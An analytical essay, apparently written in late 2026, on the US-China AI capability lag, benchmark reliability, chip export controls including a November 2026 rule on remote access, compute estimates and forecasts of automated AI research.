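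Developers can also train models to do well on particular tests, or publish only favorable results. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. In CAISI's tests, some of which are private, it matched one that was eight months old. Z.ai said GLM-5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that Chinese models generally do better on tests than in real use. If so, public scores understate the American lead. They could also create a false trend if Chinese companies have become better at preparing for the tests.

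Kimi K3's results against American models varied widely by task. Within a day of its release in July, it had beaten the best American models in front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of a lead that American officials had thought was six to 12 months. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind in cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On ExploitBench, K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 cases, while the best American models did so in about 20.

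Even so, K3 improved on GLM-5.2, which completed 11 steps of the same network attack. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that K3 was probably about six months behind in cybersecurity. A country can have the best model for one task and be half a year behind in another, so any single estimate of the gap between countries depends on which tasks the tests cover.

Estimates in months depend on which American model the analyst uses for comparison, because a Chinese model rarely scores exactly the same as an American one. Suppose American companies release one model in January and a stronger one in May, and a Chinese model released in August scores between them. The analyst could put the Chinese model seven months behind, counting from the January release, or three months behind, counting from the May release. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both countries'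 scores, which avoids this choice but assumes that progress is smoother than it is.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. If a Chinese company releases a model every six months, and each one matches American models that are four months old, the company is four months behind on release day and ten months behind just before its next release. This swing is smaller for China as a whole because several companies release models at different times, but it does not disappear.

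Figures for open-weight models are also an imperfect guide to China. They can include American models, and they leave out Chinese models whose developers keep the parameters private. The two groups still overlap heavily, because Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. Epoch AI puts the lag at four months for open-weight models since January 2026 and at an average of seven months for Chinese models since 2023. Because these figures cover different groups and different periods, the difference between them does not show that China has gained three months.

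### The part of the lead that outsiders cannot test

Most of these measurements cover only models that companies have released. Mythos Preview is a partial exception, because CAISI had access to it while the public did not. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 percentage points behind GPT-5.5, the best publicly available model in CAISI's comparison, and 36 points behind Mythos Preview. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards for these tests, so ordinary customers could not have used the full ability of either American model.

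In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many came with proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Outsiders cannot compare this model with others, so it could give OpenAI a considerable lead in mathematics that would not appear in any of the indices.

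The manuscripts do not show how many months ahead OpenAI is. Nobody outside the company can run the model on the tests used for its Chinese rivals, and a model that is very good at mathematics may be less exceptional at other work. A Chinese laboratory might also have a stronger model that it has not released, though according to ChinaTalk, holding back models is less common in China.

If American companies always wait the same amount of time before releasing their models, the true lag is longer than the measured one, but the trend is unaffected. But if they began keeping their models internal for five months instead of two, the measured lag would shrink by three months even though neither country's laboratories had changed speed. The apparent Chinese gains in 2026 could partly have come from American companies holding back more of their best work. A burst of American releases could also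 make the measured lag jump when the true one had hardly changed.

The hidden lead also includes research tools. Second Thoughts reported in the second quarter of 2026 that Google engineers felt hampered without Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that only Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos for general programming at the time.

### The race among American laboratories

Competition among American companies provides a second test of whether a small head start already compounds. If it did, the laboratory that gained one should have kept it. By the scores in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and half of the leaders held it for no more than about seven weeks.

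Some of these changes in the lead may not be real. By Epoch AI's measure, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every seven weeks. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, which is more than three times as wide as that seven-week gain. The company with the best released model may also have been behind a rival's unreleased one. But if one laboratory had been pulling away quickly, its lead would have outgrown both kinds of error. The turnover is therefore good evidence that no American laboratory had a strongly compounding lead by mid-2026.

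The frontier's speed is consistent with this. Epoch AI describes its advance as linear, whereas compounding progress would curve upwards. Progress did become 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI, but this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. AI could do little AI research at the time, so a new training method can produce an acceleration that might look like self-improvement.

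A group of leaders can also pull away without automated research. Second Thoughts argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have consistently done better than Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI because early success brought them money, customers and talented staff. It does not credit automated research, since AI tools were too weak until recently to affect overall progress much. Google had almost as much AI computing capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined but still could not keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that chips alone are not enough.

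Competition between American laboratories is a limited guide to a later stage of automation, because most of the 17 changes happened before AI could do much research. METR estimates that Anthropic's models began to improve faster only in October 2025, so the record covers just eight months after the acceleration. If AI later chooses the experiments as well as doing the programming, having the best model could become a much larger advantage.

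Chinese labs are also in a different position from American labs that fall behind. OpenAI and Anthropic both have enormous numbers of chips, so when one finds a better method, the other can soon test it at full scale. Anthropic's ability to overtake OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek could do so with a small fraction of either company's compute. American labs can also hire each other's researchers much more easily than Chinese labs can hire them.

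### The late-2026 slowdown

The case that the gap has widened recently rests mainly on Artificial Analysis's scores and on delays in China. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models. Moonshot's improved K3.1 Pro was still 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 in late November.

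A fall from third to ninth is weak evidence of a wider gap, since several companies may have released models that were only slightly better. The 18-point gap is more striking, but Artificial Analysis has changed how it calculates the index, so the scores cannot be compared directly with those from the summer. The points also do not convert directly into months. Epoch AI's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 gives a lag of six to seven months. In December, 80,000 Hours also put China six and a half months behind, across dozens of tests.

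Delays to Chinese models may affect the gap more in 2027 than they did in the November scores. The Business Times reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 and that Moonshot's Kimi K4 may not arrive until the middle of 2027. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4, which it says matches the performance of much larger models. The nine-month lag that Tom's Hardware mentions is a forecast, not a new measurement.

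The lag may have started to grow, but the evidence does not yet establish a lasting increase. Epoch AI's latest figure is ordinary for the past three years, and a nine-month lag would still be well within the range of past lags.

If the lag does grow, one likely cause is stronger defences against distillation, which people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot say have slowed both companies. Another is the new American limits on rented chips, though these took effect only on 19 November and can hardly explain scores published eight days later. American companies may also have happened to release several strong models while Chinese companies were between generations.

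None of this rules out a contribution from automated research. tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into what China produces itself and what it gets from the United States. If AI helped American laboratories speed up in early 2026 while Chinese companies distilled more of their models, the lag could have stayed at about seven months even as China came to depend more on copying. Blocking distillation would then reveal a difference in research speed that had already been growing.

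A stable lag in months is also weak evidence against compounding, because the capability gap can grow long before the lag does. Epoch AI's points are more informative. The gap between open-weight and closed models grew from about seven points in October 2025 to an average of eight in the first months of 2026. This increase is too small to suggest a runaway lead, but the figures don't cover the second half of 2026.

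Comparing how fast each country's best models improve would help to separate the explanations. Automated research should make American scores rise faster than 14 points a year, whereas restrictions on copying and chips should make Chinese scores rise more slowly. So far the reported delays point more clearly to a Chinese slowdown. The faster improvement that METR found at Anthropic could be an early sign that automated research is speeding up American progress, but the frontier on Epoch AI's index had not clearly accelerated by September.

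GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will provide a better test than another comparison made between Chinese releases. If they match American models that are about six months old, most of the apparent widening will have come from when the earlier comparisons were made. If they match only year-old American models, the lag will have grown, and the slopes of the two trend lines should show whether American labs sped up or Chinese labs slowed down.

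## Computing power and the case for chip export controls

Most people who expect a small lead in AI to compound conclude that the United States should keep advanced chips out of China. Once AI systems do the research, a laboratory's chips determine how many AI researchers it can run and how many experiments they can do. Chips are also the easiest input for Washington to withhold. China has plenty of engineers and electricity and can copy methods and data, but very few companies can make advanced chips. The AI Futures Project points out that the best chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on equipment from the United States and its allies.

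Automation would also reduce the value of China's greatest strength, its research talent. The AI Futures Project considers the possibility that China ends up with two to four times as much of this talent as the United States. That could matter a great deal while people do the research, but a laboratory that can run automated researchers equivalent to a thousand times its human staff gains little from hiring more engineers. Even if China's researchers learned to manage with smaller experiments, the number of automated researchers it could run would still depend on its chips.

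### How much compute each country has

Estimates of the American advantage range from fivefold to more than a hundredfold, mainly because they measure different things. The fivefold figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled, made at home or rented abroad. It converts them into "H100-equivalents" by comparing each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The total is 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of about 20 million in the world. If American companies could use all the rest, they would have about six times as much computing power as China, or between three and ten times given the range. A colleague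 of the analyst worked backwards from the compute needed to train and run China's models and reached almost the same total, but both estimates relied on a lot of guesswork.

The 11-fold figure in Anthropic's paper comes from a study that projected the advantage the United States would have if it tightened its restrictions. The 16-fold figure that 80,000 Hours and the Institute for Progress (IFP) use describes the current advantage. Tighter controls wouldn't shrink that advantage, so the two figures must rest on different methods or dates. Some of the difference is probably due to timing, because American companies have been buying new chips much faster than Chinese companies have.

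Other comparisons count a single year's production. Anthropic cites a projection, based on Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Comparing only these two companies understates both countries' computing power, because it omits China's other chipmakers and its imports, as well as the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites IFP's estimate that American companies together will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's newer B300 chips in 2026, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei.

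| Estimate | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Shares of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 | 5 times |
| ChinaTalk | All chips China can use, including rented and smuggled ones, against the rest of the world's | At most about 6 times |
| Study cited by Anthropic | Compute available to each country if Washington tightens its restrictions | 11 times |
| IFP and 80,000 Hours | Compute available now, including chips rented abroad | 16 times |
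| Analysis cited by Anthropic | One year's output of Nvidia and Huawei | 25 times in 2026, 50 times in 2027 |
| IFP, cited by the Hudson Institute | One year's output of the United States and Huawei | About 40 to 110 times in 2026 |

The production figures show where the ratio is heading if China cannot import or rent chips, while the others estimate where it stands now. The estimates differ less in the time lag they imply. At recent growth rates, a fivefold advantage in chips amounts to a lead of seven or eight months before accounting for any copying, and a 16-fold advantage amounts to 12 or 13 months.

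### Why the largest single project matters more than the national total

Rival companies divide up a country's chips and cannot train on each other's. Many of the chips also serve customers or run ordinary software, so only some of the country's total can go toward training any one model. Training runs are also growing. GPT-4 needed about 25,000 chips, and experts cited in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* think a single frontier model could need millions by 2030.

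The AI Futures Project therefore compares the best-equipped project in each country. It thought Google probably had the most compute of any American company, with about 15% of the world's advanced chips. In its scenario, China pools two-thirds of its chips and gives one national project 10% of the world's compute. American chips remain scattered among companies, but the leading company's share grows to 15–20%. America's fivefold national advantage therefore shrinks to 1.5 to 2 times between the leading projects, which is worth a lead of only two or three months.

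A Chinese state project could narrow the difference further by not serving customers. If the American leader had 20% of the world's compute and used half of it to run models for paying users, it would have 10% left for research, the same as a Chinese project that had 10% and served no customers.

However, China may not have enough chips for a project of that size. By ChinaTalk's count, the chips inside China make up about 9% of the world total, so a project with 10% would need all of them and some rented ones. If the 16-fold ratio is right, China has only 5 or 6% of the world's compute, and pooling two-thirds of it would give the national project about 4%. An American leader with 15 to 20% would have roughly four to six times as much, which would put it six to eight months ahead. Pooling would still help China a great deal, but it would not bring the country nearly level with the American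 leader.

### Four years of controls

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The chip limits depended on how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions to these chips a year later.

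Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the computing speed of its H200 but could move data in and out of memory very quickly. This made it poor for training but very good for running finished models. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. Washington allowed sales again that summer, and Beijing promptly warned Chinese companies against buying the chips.

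In January 2026 BIS set out terms for selling the far more powerful H200. A company may ship to China and Macau at most half as many of a given chip as it sells for use in the United States, and its customers must screen out banned remote users (Federal Register, 2026). ChinaTalk wrote that large H200 orders could drastically increase China's total computing power, but Beijing has in effect refused the chips.

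That same month, Congress was considering limits on Chinese access to rented chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) criticized the two moves for sending mixed signals about what the United States wanted. If the aim was to limit how much compute Chinese laboratories had, selling them H200s made little sense.

### The November 2026 rule

Until this autumn, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in Malaysia or Indonesia. The main effect of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published on 19 November, is to require a licence for this. An exporter needs one if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China. A data centre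 that starts serving such customers later also needs one.

The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly equivalent to 750 H100s. BIS exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. It now requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

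BIS will consider licence applications case by case rather than ban the trade outright, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is now the US government's official term for AI.) How much compute Chinese companies lose will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

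The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres. That would be little use for training a flagship model, but it might be enough for small experiments or for running automated AI researchers. If so, the rule limits large training runs more than it limits automated research, which is what the compounding argument is about.

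The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

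### What the controls have done so far

IFP estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. ChinaTalk's figures for the same two channels are 36% and 16%. By either estimate, about half of China's compute comes through channels that Washington is now trying to close. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total compute, but that total seems to leave out rented chips.

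Chinese companies now appear able to use rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk's analyst had doubted this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asia, and Moonshot prefers overseas providers for its training, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times.

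Moonshot is therefore especially exposed to the new rule. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that if Moonshot loses all overseas compute, it expects to take a year or more between major releases instead of six months, because China does not have enough spare capacity to replace that compute. Moonshot has since looked for chips to rent in Europe. It has also dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

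A longer interval between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as competitive as the last. If each Chinese model on its release day matches American models that are four months old, the average lag is seven months with a release every six months, and ten months with a release every twelve.

Another source told Reuters that the rule could push Z.ai's GLM-5.5, already late partly because of safeguards against distillation, into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

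Larger companies expect trouble too. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and delay updates. Eddie Wu said that Alibaba's shortage of compute could get worse over the next two years, and the company will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head. Their reported stocks of Nvidia chips should limit the effects of the shortage, but the start-ups have much less protection.

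These reports are good evidence that Chinese developers want more chips than they can get. Lau had no obvious reason to exaggerate bad news to people who value his company's shares. But almost everything in the reports about the November rule is a forecast, and Moonshot's forecast depends on a complete cut-off that BIS has not imposed. A consultant also suggested to the Hindustan Times that middlemen might rent out capacity in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

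Kyle Chan told VOA that safeguards against distillation would hurt Chinese laboratories sooner than limits on rented chips would, because they use American models' outputs to refine models they have already built. The chip limits will matter more for the next flagship models, which need long pre-training runs. If he is right, the full effect of the November rule won't appear in test scores until well into 2027.

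A shortage of money among Chinese companies also explains part of the American advantage in chips. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which were spending about a quarter as much on chips as American ones. These figures imply that American companies were getting 6.4 times as much new compute, and would still have been getting four times as much without controls. The difference is worth only about two months. This probably understates the effect of controls, since a company may be unable to find 100,000 smuggled chips at any price, and better chips might have helped Chinese companies raise more money. But even with free trade in chips, China would have been well behind.

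### What advocates want Washington to do

Amodei called for strong, well-enforced export controls in his January 2025 essay. Anthropic goes further in its 2028 paper, asking the government to stop smuggling, close off foreign data centres and restrict both the sale and the servicing of chipmaking machines. The company also wants a law that makes unauthorised distillation clearly illegal, and it wants American AI sold as widely as possible in the rest of the world.

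Anthropic argues that limits on chips would reinforce limits on distillation, because a follower needs a lot of compute to train on the answers it collects. This is plausible, but chip limits could also encourage distillation, since a laboratory with fewer chips has more reason to copy results that it lacks the compute to discover for itself.

The November rule meets the demand on foreign data centres. It also makes American chips harder to sell in five countries, which works against the aim of spreading American AI. BIS exempts American companies that build data centres there, so the policy may favour exports of American computing services over chips.

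The AI Futures Project's priority is enforcement. It complains that BIS has a budget of only about $200 million, and cites a CNAS proposal to spend $57 million more, with $12 million for a chip registry and random inspections and the rest for modernising the agency. The Project thinks that a few hundred million dollars could make the difference between an American lead that nearly disappears by 2030 and one that lasts until 2035 or beyond. It presents this as a judgement rather than a calculation, and says it would prefer that the two countries agree not to race at all.

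According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, senators have also proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales, tracking chips to make sure they stay where they should, and compelling allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. Nvidia has already begun to track the location of its chips.

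### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics say export controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which will make the controls useless. An article in American Affairs argues that China is now developing its own chipmaking tools mainly because it is competing in AI and needs to replace Nvidia. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors doubled to a fifth between 2023 and 2025. The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

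Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the first controls. That money has not removed the main bottlenecks, which CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) identifies as lithography machines and memory. The Chinese company CXMT has started making a type of high-speed memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, still cannot produce the most advanced chips.

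Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market is also a misleading measure of their progress. If imports disappear, they will have the whole market even if they make no more chips than before. A country that gets 90% of its chips at home could have less compute than one that gets 40% at home and imports the rest.

Even so, Beijing's refusal of the H200s supports the critics, because it suggests that the government thinks foreign chips hold back its own industry. But one executive at a large Chinese cloud company dismissed the idea that imports would slow self-sufficiency, and called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge."

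Export controls may well leave Chinese laboratories short of compute for the next few years but strengthen China's chip industry in the long run. Whether this trade-off benefits the United States depends on when automated research takes off.

### Whether scarcity makes Chinese laboratories more efficient

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that achieved more with less computing power. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* credits a "relentless focus on efficiency" for several Chinese breakthroughs. Moonshot likewise attributes Kimi K3's gains to a better architecture. On this view, export controls force Chinese researchers to find better algorithms, the same ones that advocates of controls expect the United States to find first.

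The AI Futures Project thinks the DeepSeek story is exaggerated. Early reports put the company's training budget at $6 million, but later analysis suggested its real costs were closer to $1.6 billion. DeepSeek had also bought many of its chips just before the controls took effect. Anthropic adds that researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so a shortage slows the search.

Better algorithms also offset an advantage in chips only if the side with more chips lacks them. If a Chinese laboratory discovers how to train a model with half the compute and publishes the method, American laboratories can use it too and keep the same relative advantage. If it keeps the method secret, it effectively cuts a 16-fold American advantage to 8-fold. To catch up, it would need four such discoveries while American laboratories made none of their own.

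The same Mint article, from 2025, reports that the shortage hurt Chinese companies more when they ran their models than when they trained them. Moonshot publicly acknowledged users' complaints that Kimi K2 was slow. Such shortages may matter more in future, because a laboratory that relies on AI to do its research has to run its models constantly and would get less research done without enough computing power.

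### Whether selling chips keeps China dependent

Nvidia and David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, have argued that the United States is better off if Chinese developers build on American chips. Otherwise, they say, those developers will help Huawei improve its chips and software and eventually compete with Nvidia abroad. Trump took a similar position on less advanced chips on the day he announced the new rule. "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," he said, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Nvidia lobbied against the rule and warned that it would backfire, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

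Renting chips to China is easier to justify than selling them, because a data centre can cut off a customer that rents, whereas a buyer owns the chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that Washington may have deliberately left remote access open to see what Chinese companies were doing, protect American companies' market share and keep something to threaten China with later.

China does not have to accept dependence on American chips, which weakens the dependence argument. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes a "dual-track" policy in which officials tell laboratories to run their models on Chinese chips while considering whether to let them use H200s for advanced research. If they allow it, China would get American chips for the research that matters most to a compounding lead, and its own chipmakers would still have customers.

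Chinese developers depend on Nvidia for now. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to fix such problems. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

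Leverage over rented chips is also useful only if Washington acts in time, because a laboratory that loses access to the chips keeps every model it has trained on them. If AI research does start to compound and Washington waits for proof before cutting off access, its rival may by then have used the chips to build much of its first automated researcher.

### How Beijing might respond

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion" and promised unspecified measures to protect Chinese interests. American officials take the risk of retaliation seriously. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

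Anthropic expects a large American lead to make cooperation easier, because Beijing would have more reason to agree to terms on AI safety. This argument is more convincing if the lead is useful but limited. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage would have little to lose by trying to prevent it. Advocates who say chips will determine the future therefore have to explain why China would accept losing access to them.

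This is especially dangerous because nearly all advanced chips come from Taiwan, and a war over the island could destroy the supply that the American advantage depends on. Neither Anthropic nor the AI Futures Project includes this risk in its estimate of how long controls could keep the United States ahead.

So far China has responded cautiously, which fits the earlier evidence that Beijing does not expect a runaway lead. If Beijing came to expect one, its past restraint would be a poor predictor of how it would respond.

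### Who profits from the argument

Anthropic would gain from controls that weakened its Chinese competitors, while Nvidia, which argues against controls, would gain from selling to those competitors. Both companies present their commercial interests as the national interest, so it makes sense to look for the views of people with different incentives.

Chinese executives themselves say that a lack of chips holds back Chinese laboratories. In January, Lin Junyang gave this as his reason for doubting that a Chinese company would soon lead the world in AI. The AI Futures Project, which sells neither chips nor models, agrees that the shortage is holding Chinese laboratories back.

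The further claim that the effect of a shortage will compound has no such support from people who would lose by it. It comes from American developers and from forecasters who expected a rapid takeoff before they turned to chip policy. The claim may still be true, but Chinese companies' complaints don't confirm it, because the companies would complain just as much about a shortage that delayed them by a fixed number of months.

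### Reasons for controls that need no compounding

BIS says it wants to stop China from using advanced AI to develop weapons, spy on and disrupt computer networks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. These reasons would apply even if AI did not speed up AI research and American and Chinese models improved at the same steady pace for decades.

C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) provides some evidence that organisations connected to the Chinese state want the chips. It lists procurement documents from such bodies, including a contract to supply four of Nvidia's restricted A100s to a state institute for communications technology. A university that has supplied a marine design institute asked for two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. Limits on large data centres would not stop orders this small, so the military case for export controls depends more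 on good enforcement against smuggling than on a low ceiling on China's total compute.

Controls can also lengthen China's lag without any compounding. Suppose China lost all its rented and smuggled chips, or about 45% of its compute by IFP's estimate. America's compute advantage would grow from 16-fold to 29-fold. At recent growth rates, that would raise the predicted lag from 12 or 13 months to 15 or 16, if China had no help from distillation. That is within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to lock in, so Anthropic's range does not depend on a software intelligence explosion. But it would take an unusually successful policy, because Washington cannot take back chips that are already in China and no defence will stop all distillation.

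People who think diffusion matters most have their own reason to support controls, since factories and armies that use AI widely need chips to run it. A shortage would slow China's adoption as well as its research, and leave Huawei with fewer chips to sell abroad.

Compounding does change how much it is worth giving up for export controls. In the calculation above, halving China's compute delays it by a little over three months, and China makes up that time once it can produce enough chips of its own. That delay might justify the lost sales and some diplomatic friction, but hardly a serious risk of war. Only a lead that grows by itself could justify ranking the enforcement of chip controls above every other priority, including national defence, as the AI Futures Project wants Washington to do.

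## How the verdict changes with the date

Export controls slow China for a limited time, so their value depends on whether AI takes over AI research within that time. The AI Futures Project, which wants Washington to put chip controls above every other priority, accepts this. It expected the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028, and says "China will be in a strong position" if the intelligence explosion doesn't come until the 2030s.

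The same takeoff can therefore favour different sides at different dates. Take the earlier example of an American laboratory that makes three years of progress in one year, with a Chinese rival that starts accelerating six months later. In Forethought's equations, the rival's speed depends on how many chips it has:

| Rival's chips, compared with the leader's | Capability gap when the leader finishes | Time until the rival reaches the same level |
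|---|---|---|
| A quarter as many | 2.3 years of progress | 22 months |
| The same number | 1.5 years of progress | 6 months |
| Twice as many | 0.7 years of progress | 2 months |

The first row is roughly where a Chinese national project might be today if the government pooled the country's chips. The other two rows are possible positions for the 2030s. If both sides continued at the same speeds, a rival with twice as many chips would overtake the American laboratory within another six months.

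### When China could make its own chips

The AI Futures Project thinks China may be able to make large numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre. Strong enforcement could delay this until the late 2030s, but only if Washington also restricts the equipment and components that Chinese chipmakers need.

Lithography is probably the slowest part to replace. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the most advanced chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) says that Chinese contacts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 thought a usable Chinese EUV machine was about five years away. Even if one is ready in 2031, chipmakers will need more time to install enough machines and learn to use them reliably.

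China can make weaker chips before then. Graylin and colleagues mention congressional projections that it will produce a chip as good as Nvidia's H200 in 2028. But American laboratories already use better chips than the H200, and producing a chip that good does not mean China can make millions of them.

Practitioners at the conference estimate that Huawei's current processors are about two generations behind the leading ones. The company makes up for this by linking many chips together, with 8,192 in its new Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Alvin Wang Graylin, one of the contributors, thinks this is an expensive but workable way to train models, though it does much less to reduce the cost of running them. That is a serious weakness for automated research, which depends on running models constantly.

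Linking weaker chips also uses up scarce factory capacity. The AI Futures Project cites an analysis of an earlier Huawei system that needed about twice as much processor and memory area as Nvidia's to deliver the same performance. That system used processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, so one built with Chinese parts could need even more area.

China's supply of memory may improve sooner than its supply of processors. CXMT could triple its supply of high-speed memory without building a new factory if it raised the usable share of its output from a fifth to three-fifths. SMIC, which makes processors, has limited capacity that is expanding slowly, largely because it struggles to get high-end chipmaking tools, according to the Hindustan Times.

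This evidence fits the AI Futures Project's estimate of the early 2030s or later, but does not show how much later. Some of it comes from private conversations with Chinese contacts who want Washington to relax its restrictions and so have a reason to stress their difficulties. They also thought Washington was more likely to grant access to TSMC's factories than to EUV machines. With that access, China could have advanced chips well before its own factories could make them.

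### Electricity and talent in the 2030s

China's advantage in electricity helps it little while it is short of chips, because a country can use only as many chips as it both has and can power. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to find enough electricity for its chips in 2027 and 2028, but concedes that a takeoff in the 2030s would favour China on electricity too.

By then, Chinese factories might be making chips in large numbers while American companies waited for new power stations. Abundant electricity would also make it easier for China to use less efficient chips. But the AI Futures Project does not estimate when electricity will replace chips as the main constraint, so this Chinese advantage is plausible but its size is unknown.

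Human talent also matters more if automation comes late. China has four times America's population and produces twice as many STEM PhDs. But the United States recruits from the whole world, and the AI Futures Project isn't sure which country has the larger pool of talent. A later date also gives Chinese researchers and engineers more time to improve algorithms and chipmaking.

A long chip shortage could wear down this advantage. An investor in Shanghai told the Hindustan Times that top Chinese engineers might change jobs or leave the country if they could not get enough computing power.

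### When AI research might be automated

Forecasts of automated AI research changed considerably during 2026. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project's model put autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as an AI good enough at programming that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

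In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used a new method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast as they would without AI, a gain of 1. He thought the gain was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to programmers working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028. If the gain doubled only every ten months, it would arrive in early 2030, close to the earliest estimates for large-scale Chinese chip production.

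The forecasts changed again in November, after METR published its study of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. The study is difficult for outsiders to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

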